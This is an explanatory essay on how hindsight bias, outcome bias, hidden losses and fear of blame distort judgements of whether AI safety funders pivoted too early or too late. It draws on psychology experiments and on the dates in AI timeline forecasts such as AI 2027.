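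To see how the skew might affect the invented funder, suppose it receives ten separate warnings over the years, each with a 20% chance of being real. As before, a needless pivot does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 9. On average, eight of the warnings will be false and two will be real.

If the funder acts on all ten warnings, it can expect to lose 8 units on needless pivots, all of which will be on record. It will also avoid an expected loss of 18 units, which nobody will record because it won't happen. Acting every time is clearly better than ignoring all ten, but a funder that waits may take a long time to find that out. There is a 51% chance that the first three warnings are all false, so about half of the funders that wait will see no harm from ignoring those three. About one in nine will get through all ten unharmed.

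### Why bad experiences go uncorrected

A funder that has tried an early pivot can also learn the wrong lesson from it. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the *hot stove effect*, after a cat in Mark Twain that sits on a hot stove lid and will never sit on a cold one either. If a funder's first early pivot goes unusually well, it will probably pivot early again and learn from further experience that it was lucky. If the first one goes unusually badly, the funder avoids early pivots from then on, so it never discovers that it was unlucky and its opinion of them stays too low.

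Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias appears even if people merely try the disappointing option less often. In his example, an option's payoffs vary around an average of zero. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the average of those two results is positive, but only once more if it is negative.

Suppose the first two results average +1. The next ten will average about zero, so the learner's final estimate will be around 2/12, or 0.17, which is close to the truth. If the first two average −1, the learner sees only one more result, and the final estimate will be around −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad ones shift the final estimate more. When the results have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of learners end with an estimate below zero.

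These learners correctly average everything they have seen. Denrell also considers ideal learners, who start with a reasonable prior belief and allow correctly for how little evidence they have. Their beliefs are right on average, but he shows that under standard assumptions most of these learners still end up too pessimistic.

The effect depends on people learning only about the option they choose, which is partly true of a funder. A funder that doesn't pivot still finds out whether powerful AI arrives, so it can check its timelines either way. But it doesn't find out how a pivot would have gone, including how quickly its staff could have found good projects and how much those projects would have achieved. A funder with one bad experience might therefore keep an accurate estimate of *p* but permanently overestimate the cost of pivoting, or underestimate what a timely pivot can do.

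Some evidence suggests that the hot stove effect changes real decisions. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, cites Dittmar and Duchin's study of chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had worked at a firm that went bankrupt or suffered another financial shock later borrowed and invested less. The effect would predict this, though some of them may simply have learned that debt is dangerous.

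*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the position of a funder that has always waited. About 300 people drew coloured balls from two identical bags, and one colour lost them points. The experimenters arranged the first 16 draws to make one bag seem safer, then let participants choose freely 84 times. When three-quarters of the balls were the losing colour, people tried both bags and largely lost their false belief, with the difference they perceived between the bags falling from about 14 percentage points to about 1.

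When only a quarter of the balls were costly, the belief persisted. The average difference started at about 9 points and was still 7 at the end. A funder that has kept its old plan through several quiet years is in a similar position, since things usually go well and it can easily credit its own choice.

The result may be fragile, however. In a companion experiment, where the balls either won points or did nothing, the false belief did not last. Vanlooy and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people may be more likely to credit their own choices for avoiding a loss than for winning something. They also warn that 84 quick choices between two bags may not resemble real-life decisions.

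Showing people what they missed would help, but probably not completely. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants chose repeatedly between options, one of which gradually improved or got worse. In the later part of the task, when that option was improving, they made the better choice 44% of the time if they saw only the results of their own choices, and 52% if they also saw the results of the options they didn't choose. When it was getting worse, they made the better choice 67% of the time without the extra results and 64% with them. So people were slow to notice an improving alternative even when they saw all the results.

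A funder could counter the hot stove effect by trying early pivots again after a bad result. Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, or remembering less reliably, makes people more willing to take risks and try new things, but also more likely to persist with options that are bad. Some early pivots fail because they were poor ideas, and a funder that ignores its failures will repeat those as well.

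### When nobody is left to review the decision

Judging a strategy in hindsight assumes that somebody survives to look back. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short blog post, describes two hypothetical civilisations that face the same risk from asteroids. One watches the sky, deflects whatever is coming, and considers its policy a success. The other does nothing. If no asteroid hits, it also considers its policy a success, and if one does, nobody is left to call the policy a failure.

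If neglect gave a civilisation a 1% chance of destruction each year (an invented figure), about 61 in 100 neglectful civilisations would last fifty years. Each would have a perfect safety record, so a historian who visited only the survivors would never find a case of fatal neglect. Likewise, if an AI safety funder pivots too late to prevent human extinction, nobody will be left to review the decision, so any review that people do read will come from a world in which late pivots were survivable.

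This applies only to the very worst outcomes. After an AI accident that killed thousands of people, plenty of reviewers would look hard for funders and officials who had ignored warnings. Survivors can also learn from near misses, as the neglectful civilisation could if it counted the asteroids that passed close by. The missing review explains why a clean record is poor evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think that extinction is likely. A funder has to estimate the probability of extinction from other evidence.

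### How much would hidden losses distort a judgement?

A judge who sees only part of the harm may in effect use the wrong pivot threshold. Let *a* be the share of the cost of a premature pivot that the judge sees, and *b* the share of the cost of a late one. If the judge ignores whatever is out of sight, the judged threshold is

*aC* / (*aC* + *bL*).

With *C* = 1 and *L* = 9, the true threshold is 10%. If the judge sees all of *C* but only a third of *L*, *L* appears to be 3, and the judged threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The judge will call a pivot at 20% reckless, although it was well justified.

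The same judge would condemn the funder that acted on all ten warnings. That funder lost 8 units through needless pivots and avoided losing 18, but the judge would see only 6 of those 18. A judge can make this error without any omission bias, but the two errors can add up. A judge who also counted harm from a premature pivot double, like some of the students in the vaccine experiment, would have a threshold of 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

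But much of the harm from a premature pivot is invisible as well, because the abandoned research is as counterfactual as the short-term projects that a late funder never started. When the invented funder closes its theoretical programme, observers see the broken contracts and scattered teams, but not the results the programme would have produced in its ninth year or the students its researchers would have trained. If powerful AI came later and caused a catastrophe that the missing theory would have prevented, there might be nobody left to review that mistake either.

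If the judge sees only half of *C* and a third of *L*, the judged threshold falls back to 0.5/(0.5 + 3), or about 14%. The judge would now approve of acting on all ten warnings, because the visible benefit (6 units) would exceed the visible cost (4 units). If the judge sees equal shares of *C* and *L*, the shares cancel out and the threshold is correct, however small they are.

| Share of *C* that the judge sees | Share of *L* that the judge sees | Judged threshold |
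|---|---|---|
| All | All | 10% |
| All | A third | 25% |
| Half | A third | 14% |
| A third | A third | 10% |
| A quarter | A third | 8% |

The argument that judges overlook late pivots therefore holds only if a larger share of the loss is hidden when a pivot is late than when it is premature. Nobody seems to have measured either share for AI safety funders. A careful judge could also correct for the hidden part, for example by tripling the visible loss if they know it is only a third of the total.

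In business, people often don't see the failures of bold projects. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias* presents a model in which firms are more likely to hear of other firms' successes than of their failures, and cites earlier work by Denrell, who concluded that this kind of selection spreads risky management practices. The same could happen among funders. A funder that pivots early and succeeds will probably publicise it, whereas one whose short-term programme fails may close it quietly. Other funders would then think early pivots are safer than they are.

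Some losses from late pivots are easy to see. If a legislature votes down an AI safety law and the harm it addressed then occurs, anyone can read the bill and the list of votes. If a funder refuses a grant, the applicant still has the proposal and may carry out the project with someone else's money, which gives a fair idea of what the funder turned down. In the earlier example, the donors who waited for famine to be declared in Somalia left a dated record of the warnings and their delay.

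Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, describe a similar case. In 2015, Dennis and his colleagues warned New Zealand's government and businesses that a pandemic could break their supply chains, but neither made noticeable changes. When an alarming virus appeared in China five years later, the team phoned the firms that had taken part in their study and urged them to reread the report, but it was too late. Dennis has an obvious interest in showing that he was right, but the warning was public and came years before the harm.

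In an example from the same article, other companies provide a rough counterfactual. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami disrupted its production, Toyota required suppliers to hold up to six months' supply of computer chips. During a worldwide shortage in the first half of 2021, Toyota ran at 92% of capacity while Ford and General Motors ran at 60%. The companies differed in other ways, so the 32-point gap is not an exact measure of the effect of preparing too late, but it is far better evidence than a reviewer of AI safety grants is likely to have.

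With so little evidence, a judge can overestimate a hidden loss as easily as overlook it. An applicant whose proposal was refused has an incentive to say that the project would have changed everything, and the funder can't prove otherwise. If the true loss from a late pivot is 9 units but a judge who hears such claims believes it is 27, the judged threshold falls to 1/28, or about 4%, and the judge will be too hard on funders that wait.

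## Hindsight bias and outcome bias, with forecasts of AI as the test

Even a reviewer who could measure every hidden loss would know whether powerful AI arrived, which the funder did not know when it decided. That knowledge can distort the reviewer's verdict in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to give a result more weight in judging a decision than it merits as evidence about that decision.

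A reviewer can have either bias without the other. Suppose the invented funder put the chance of powerful AI within three years at 20%, pivoted, and saw nothing happen. One reviewer reads the minutes and agrees that 20% was a reasonable estimate and that 10% was the right threshold for pivoting, but shows outcome bias by still calling the pivot a bad decision because it wasted money. A second reviewer has no minutes and tries to work out what a sensible person would have thought at the time. Knowing that nothing happened, this reviewer settles on 3% and condemns the pivot because 3% is below the threshold. The second reviewer applies the right rule, but to an estimate distorted by hindsight bias. Reading the minutes might change the second reviewer's mind, but it did not prevent the first reviewer's outcome bias.

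### How large the biases are

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the experiments that made hindsight bias well known. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he gave students at Israeli universities short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event ended, but each group was given a different ending, so most of these students were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the account.

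English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people thought an ending more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told that an ending had happened roughly doubled its apparent odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4), and the effect was larger for unlikely endings.

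The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after several defeats. Someone looking back at a forecast of AI may similarly feel that the decisive evidence was easy to see all along.

Telling people to ignore the ending barely helped. When 80 other students tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, their estimates of its probability still rose by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students had said, which is close to what someone reviewing another person's decision has to do. Those who knew an ending overestimated the probability uninformed students had given it by 8.7 points.

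Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, used 890 people to repeat the experiment on ignoring the ending, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that means about 73% of the people who know an ending think it more likely than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in their main analysis. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 55% on the same measure. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication, dated 2024, but its summary is so similar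 to that of Seda and colleagues' study that the two may describe the same data.

The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with smaller effects for real events than for general-knowledge questions. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and called the effect small. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about. Many reviewers with hindsight bias will therefore reach the same verdict they would have reached without it.

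*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the classic work on outcome bias, reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles. The students knew that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In one case, a surgeon weighed a known chance of success and decided to operate. Students rated the decision, or the person who made it, more highly if the result was good. Students who were asked whether results should affect their ratings said no, but results affected them anyway. In the gambles, students also thought better of a choice if the rejected option turned out badly.

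The first of these studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and again found that results affected ratings. This time each person read about only one result, so the bias doesn't depend on comparing a success with a failure.

### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

Reviewers of a pivot have to compare a probability with a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people do this in hindsight, with a threshold of 10%. They played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 students at Stanford. In one version, a planning committee in Duluth had to decide whether to hire an operator for a new drawbridge in winter, when the river is usually frozen and no ships use it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year. Without one, ice or debris could get stuck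 under the bridge and cause a flood, which would do about $1 million of damage. The committee's chairman told the students to hire the operator if they thought the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

In the second version, the city had decided not to hire anyone. A barge had broken loose and jammed under the bridge, the river had flooded a bakery, and the bakery was suing. The same actors gave practically the same evidence, this time as witnesses in court. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in forty years. The judge told the students to hold the city responsible only if the probability of a flood was above 10%, based on the information available when the city decided.

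The third version was the same trial with warnings about hindsight. At the start, the judge asked the students to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that everyone has perfect vision in hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways the accident might not have happened. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine there had been no flood, and to consider the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter watching for one.

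| What the students heard | Number of students | Share in favour of the operator, or against the city |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| Trial after the flood | 26 | 58% |
| Trial after the flood, with warnings | 25 | 56% |

Most of the students who knew about the flood thought the city had been negligent, although three-quarters of those who did not know had made the same choice as the city. The warnings had no detectable effect, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may not have followed the instruction to imagine other outcomes. Earlier studies that did reduce the bias required people to state reasons things might have gone differently.

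The students' probabilities moved much less than their verdicts. The paper gives separate average estimates for students on each side, which combine to about 9% before the flood and 13% afterwards. These figures are rough because a few high estimates pull up the averages, but they show that a four-point shift can reverse a majority when the threshold lies in between. A small bias can therefore matter a great deal to a funder whose probability was close to its threshold, and hardly at all to one that changed strategy at 60%.

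Hindsight bias may not have caused the change. Among students who judged after the flood, those who sided against the city gave it an average chance of about 18%. Among those who judged beforehand, the students who wanted to hire the operator gave it 16%. Students who took the opposite side averaged about 7% in both groups. Some students may have first decided whether the city was to blame, then chosen a probability above or below 10% to match. If so, their verdicts would show outcome bias, and they would have used the probabilities to justify those verdicts afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski think hindsight bias is the better explanation but concede that the data could fit either.

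The experiment also doesn't show which group was right. People may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused any harm, in which case the students at the planning hearing were too relaxed, and knowing about the flood partly corrected that error. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, also encourages people to look for someone to blame. Whatever the explanation, if the city had asked a group of careful people for advice before the flood, most would have told it to save the money, and most of a similar group would have blamed it afterwards.

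### Quiet periods and disasters

The flood made inaction look worse, and the same bias should make early action look worse when nothing happens. There is some evidence that it does. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events that had not.

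Casper, Benedict and Perry's experiment on police searches, summarised by Kamin and Rachlinski, is a closer analogy to a premature pivot. The legality of a search does not depend on what the police find. Yet both students and adults called for jury service sympathised more with a man suing over a search when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence against him.

Hindsight bias could lead a reviewer to condemn funders who made the right decision, whether they pivoted or kept their old plan. Suppose the reviewer doubles the odds of whatever happened, as people did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment, and that funders should pivot when the probability of powerful AI within three years is above 10%. One funder has good reason to put the probability at 15%, so it pivots, and powerful AI doesn't arrive. The reviewer thinks the probability was really about 8%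 and calls the pivot premature and reckless. Another funder has good reason to put the probability at 6%, so it keeps its old plan, and powerful AI arrives. The reviewer thinks the probability was about 11% and calls the funder negligent.

The two errors may not balance out. If most warnings are false, reviewers will look back on quiet periods more often than on disasters. In the earlier example of ten warnings, hindsight would make early action look worse after the eight false ones and better after the two real ones. But unlikely outcomes had the larger effect on the odds people gave, so the bias against waiting could be stronger in the rare cases when disaster comes.

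Reviewers can be harsh after a disaster. In 2009 a group of Italian scientists and a government official met to discuss the risk of an earthquake near L'Aquila. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted the group of manslaughter for failing to warn the public and sentenced them to six years in prison. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) gives this as an example of hindsight bias, arguing that the court thought the group should have known more than they did. The example is not clear-cut, because the prosecution mainly objected that officials had falsely reassured people, which would have been wrong whether or not an earthquake followed. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence.

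### When a result is fair evidence

Results can still be useful evidence for reviewers. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who knows of four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win a fifth such war, that person can reasonably put their chances in such wars above 50%. A result can also reveal something about the decision itself, for example if an inquiry after a disaster finds that the funder received a warning and never opened it. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, judges must often decide whether an outcome is evidence of the quality of a decision, but courts have handled this inconsistently.

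For forecasts, probability theory says exactly how much a result should count. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 2%. Before the event is due, a funder trusts them equally, meaning that it thinks there is a 50% chance that the first has the right probability and a 50% chance that the second does. If the first is right, the chance that nothing happens is 80%. If the second is right, it is 98%. When nothing happens, trust in the first forecaster should therefore fall to

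0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 45%.

If the event does happen, trust in the first forecaster should rise to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. The table shows the same calculation for two bolder forecasts, with the second forecaster still at 2%.

| First forecaster's probability | Trust in the first if nothing happens | Trust in the first if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 91% |
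| 45% | 36% | 96% |
| 80% | 17% | 98% |

So a quiet period is weak evidence against a forecaster who said 20%. If the two forecasters gave the same probabilities for a long series of similar, independent events, it would take about eleven that didn't happen to cancel out the evidence from one that did.

The calculation also shows that later results can give a funder reason to stop preparing even if it was right to start. A funder that trusts both forecasters equally should give the event an 11% chance, just above a threshold of 10%, so it is right to pivot. If nothing happens, and the forecasters repeat their predictions for the next period, its estimate should fall to 10.1%. If nothing happens again, the estimate should fall to 9.2%, and the funder should stop preparing.

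Forecasts spread over many years are much harder to test. Someone might give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 20% chance of taking more than 60, which is a bold claim about the near future. But if 60 years passed with no such AI, an observer who had at first trusted this forecaster and a rival equally would lower their trust in the forecaster only from 50% to 17%, even if the rival had been certain it would take that long. A reviewer in the first decade would have almost no evidence except the direction of progress, unless the forecaster had also made predictions that people could check sooner.

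### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, has probably attracted more verdicts of this kind than any other AI forecast. It is a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own programming in early 2027, its AI systems then speed up AI research, and by about the end of the year they are far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

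The dates in the story were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The most likely year can still be improbable if the forecast is spread over many years. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 25% chance and no other year more than 20% considers 2027 the most likely year, but also thinks there is a 75% chance that it will be some other year.

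A median of 2028 means that Kokotajlo thought 2027 would probably end without human-level AI. If it does, that will count only slightly against him. For illustration, if he had put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2027 at 45% and a sceptic had put it at 2%, someone who trusted them equally should then lower their trust in Kokotajlo from 50% to 36%, as in the second row of the table. A reader who believed he had promised human-level AI in 2027 would lower it nearly to zero.

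The authors are partly responsible for that misunderstanding, because they put the year in the title and a vivid story with dates is far easier to remember than a set of probabilities. This is a fair criticism of how they presented their forecast, but it has no bearing on whether their probabilities were reasonable.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected human-level AI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The following month his group, the AI Futures Project, published a new forecasting model that also gave later dates than its previous one. Some news coverage presented this as a retreat. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The group objected that the coverage misrepresented its statements, partly because the scenario's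 dates had never been its median forecast.

Kokotajlo came to think his 2028 forecast was too early and moved it to about 2030. But 2027 had not begun, so events had not yet tested the original forecast. By April, his forecast for an automated coder had moved earlier again. Anyone who took the later dates as a refutation should, by the same reasoning, have taken the April update as a partial vindication. It makes more sense to ask what evidence changed his mind each time and how strong it was.

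Some of that evidence came from the scenario's detailed predictions for 2025, which the AI Futures Project graded in February 2026. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. The scenario places the automation of programming in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen in March 2028.

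The authors were grading their own work, and nine months is a short time over which to judge the pace of progress. But these results are far better evidence than the change in dates, because the predictions were on record before anyone knew the outcomes. They count against the scenario's speed, and also against any forecast from April 2025 that AI progress was about to stop. They would have given a funder that had put the chance of powerful AI within three years at 20% reason to check its estimate, but little reason to regret having made it.

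### Refuted, then vindicated

When there was talk of an AI bubble, sceptics argued that people with short timelines had been badly wrong and had damaged their credibility. They pointed out that investors did not seem to expect human-level AI soon, and that most AI researchers doubted it too. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AI with general human abilities.

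The survey was relevant to decisions made at the time because it reported what experts then believed, but it did not settle whether to act. People who call something unlikely may mean 5% or 30%, and a funder with a threshold of 10% needs to know which. The survey does not show whether most researchers put the chance above or below 10%. It also asked about a method of building AI rather than a date.

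Share prices were weaker evidence still. AI companies could be worth a great deal because their products help office workers, even if human-level AI is decades away, and investors could lose a lot of money even if the technology works. A crash would have been a reason to expect somewhat slower progress, because companies would have had less money to spend on it, but it could not have shown that a funder had been foolish to pivot six months earlier.

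In 2026 some people drew the opposite conclusion. One was a former journalist who in 2015 had gone to a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. He was alarmed to find people there talking mainly about AI, and he published an article saying he worried that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. Eleven years later he wrote that he had obviously been wrong, and that people who had staked their careers on AI had made a far better bet than he had imagined. He now works for a large funder of AI safety, so he has an interest in this view, though people rarely criticise their own past work so plainly.

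He thought that he should not have dismissed the possibility in 2015 that AI would soon matter enormously, but not that he should have adopted the AI safety community's exact views. The evidence supports him. If one person in 2015 had given rapid progress in AI a 20% chance and another had given it 2%, the progress since then should raise trust in the first person from 50% to 91%. But rapid progress is a different event from the arrival of AI that transforms the world, and many people who predicted rapid progress still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

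Hindsight could also affect his choice of examples. He recalled meeting several people at the conference who went on to do influential work on AI. People whose bold predictions failed are harder to remember. He did mention one such group, the Extropians, futurists whose record he considered a warning against this kind of speculation. His best evidence was a set of predictions for AI in 2025 that two forecasters from the AI safety community wrote down at the end of 2024. These proved very accurate. Their main error was to underestimate how much money AI companies would make.

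People can also be right about AI progress but wrong to pivot. Several readers replied that the journalist's essay showed that AI safety advocates had foreseen the technology, but not that their work had made it safer. AI companies might have studied how their systems work anyway, because customers want reliable products. Early enthusiasts may even have made matters worse by encouraging the founders of companies that are now racing to build more powerful AI. In the pivot threshold, the events of 2026 are evidence about *p* but much weaker evidence about *L*, because *L* depends on how much good a timely pivot would have done.

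The same distinction applies to people who acted on modest probabilities. The philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* cited an estimate that human-level AI had an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. A funder that believed this estimate, and thought preparing too late would be twenty times as bad as preparing too early, had good reason to start, because its threshold for acting was a probability of about 5%. Talk of a bubble in 2025 did not show that the funder had been wrong. The progress of 2026 is a reason to trust the 8% estimate over a lower one, and perhaps to think it was too low. But 2036 is still ten years away, and a reviewer judging the funder's 2022 decision will mostly have to look at what people knew then.

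## When accountability favours waiting

Leaders know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, and some choose a strategy partly to protect themselves from blame. Such a leader may pivot too late even if they estimate the probability of short timelines accurately and weigh the harms of pivoting and waiting fairly.

### A leader who wants only to avoid blame

Suppose the director of the invented funder cares about nothing except blame. A needless early pivot brings blame *E*. A late pivot brings blame *B*, but only if people trace the loss to the director, which happens with probability *a*. (In the earlier formula for judges who miss hidden costs, *a* was a share of costs.) The expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *E* for pivoting now and *p* × *a* × *B* for waiting, so the director pivots only when

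*p* > *E* / (*E* + *aB*).

If blame matches harm, *E* is 1 and *B* is 9. If people trace every late pivot to the director, the director's threshold is 10%, which is also the right threshold for society. If they trace only one in ten, *aB* falls to 0.9 and the director's threshold rises to 1/1.9, or about 53%.

| Chance that people trace a late pivot to the director | Director's threshold |
|---|---|
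| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 2% | 85% |

At a 30% probability of short timelines, society's expected loss is 2.7 units from waiting and 0.7 from pivoting. But the director expects 0.27 units of blame for waiting and 0.7 for pivoting, and so waits.

The formula assumes that people always trace a needless pivot to whoever ordered it. If they traced only half of needless pivots, the threshold would fall from 53% to 36%. But a needless pivot is probably easier to trace than a late one, because the lateness may come to light only years afterwards, when the director has another job and a dozen other funders have made the same mistake.

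Few leaders care only about blame. A director who gives harm and blame equal weight has a threshold of 17%, and one who cares ten times as much about blame as about harm has a threshold of 38%. So a modest concern for reputation does little damage in this example, unless the probability is close to the right threshold.

### Changes that create victims

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked participants to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decisions.

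Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. If a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also more likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so they weren't avoiding the decision out of laziness.

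Tetlock and Boettger think that people's dislike of losses and their fear of blame for imposing losses on an identifiable group reinforced each other. A pivot also creates such a group, the researchers who lose their grants. But losing a grant is much less serious than dying from a side effect, so the pressure on a funder may be weaker. The experiment also can't show whether the accountable participants were wrong. Tetlock and Boettger point out that a choice can look irrational in one ethical or political framework and reasonable in another.

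Real drug regulators have complained of the same pressure. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Patients injured by a bad drug can testify, but those who die waiting for a good one seldom know it exists.

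AIDS was an exception. In 1988 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. They knew which drugs they were waiting for and which agency was holding them up, so in the model's terms they had raised *a*. The agency made promising treatments available sooner.

Fear of blame does not make regulators too cautious about everything. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting good ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated the best figure would be around 25%. For prostate cancer, they favoured a stricter standard than the usual one. Fear of blame alone would not explain a standard that is too strict for one disease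 and too lax for another.

Accountability can also improve decisions. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that it virtually always affects how people decide, but not always for the better. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed the research in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

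Accountability affects people differently depending on whether they know their audience's views and whether they have already taken a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that people who know the audience's views and have no past commitments to defend will take the easy option and agree. They expected people who had already committed themselves to look for more reasons why they were right, and people who did not know the audience's views to think most carefully.

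A new director whose board favours the theoretical programme will probably find merit in it, and a director who has defended it in public for five years may defend it harder as evidence against it grows. A board that wants an honest assessment should keep its opinion to itself until the director has finished.

### Why voters don't reward preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied accountability outside the laboratory by comparing votes, disaster damage and federal spending in American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

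Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and extra projects might prevent less damage if the government had already picked the most urgent ones. Even so, the government spent almost sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

The obvious explanation is that voters cannot see the damage that preparation prevents. Healy and Malhotra consider this possible, but their tests did more to cast doubt on other explanations than to support this one. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit was probably not the main cause. Voters also didn't reward larger projects, which should have been easier to notice.

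Voters may instead have rewarded relief simply because they like receiving money. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it funded shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness paid for in that way.

Whatever the reason, these voters gave presidents little incentive to prepare for disasters. Disaster damage had no clear effect on the vote either, although damage in the year before an election may have reduced support for the president's party. A president could neglect preparation at little political risk and win votes after a disaster by sending relief payments.

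A funder's director might have a similar opportunity. Suppose that after a late pivot the director hands out emergency grants and earns credit that offsets 0.5 units of blame. The expected blame for waiting falls from *p* × 0.9 to *p* × 0.4, and the director's threshold rises from 53% to 71%. But donors to AI safety are fewer than voters and usually better informed, and some would ask why the director hadn't made the grants earlier.

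### Being wrong in company

So far the director's blame has not depended on what other funders do. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explain why it might. They imagine two managers who decide in turn whether to make an investment. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers receive useful information, and two able managers tend to receive the same information because it is about the same facts. Less able managers receive only noise.

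Employers later see how the investment turned out and whether the managers agreed. If both invested and lost money, both may be able managers who relied on the same misleading evidence. If they disagreed, it is more likely that at least one was guessing. The second manager therefore has a reason to copy the first, even when the second's own information favours the opposite choice.

The argument depends on able people making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, agreement would be much weaker evidence of ability, and the second manager would have less reason to copy the first. AI forecasters seem to meet this condition fairly well, since they read the same company announcements and study the same graphs of progress.

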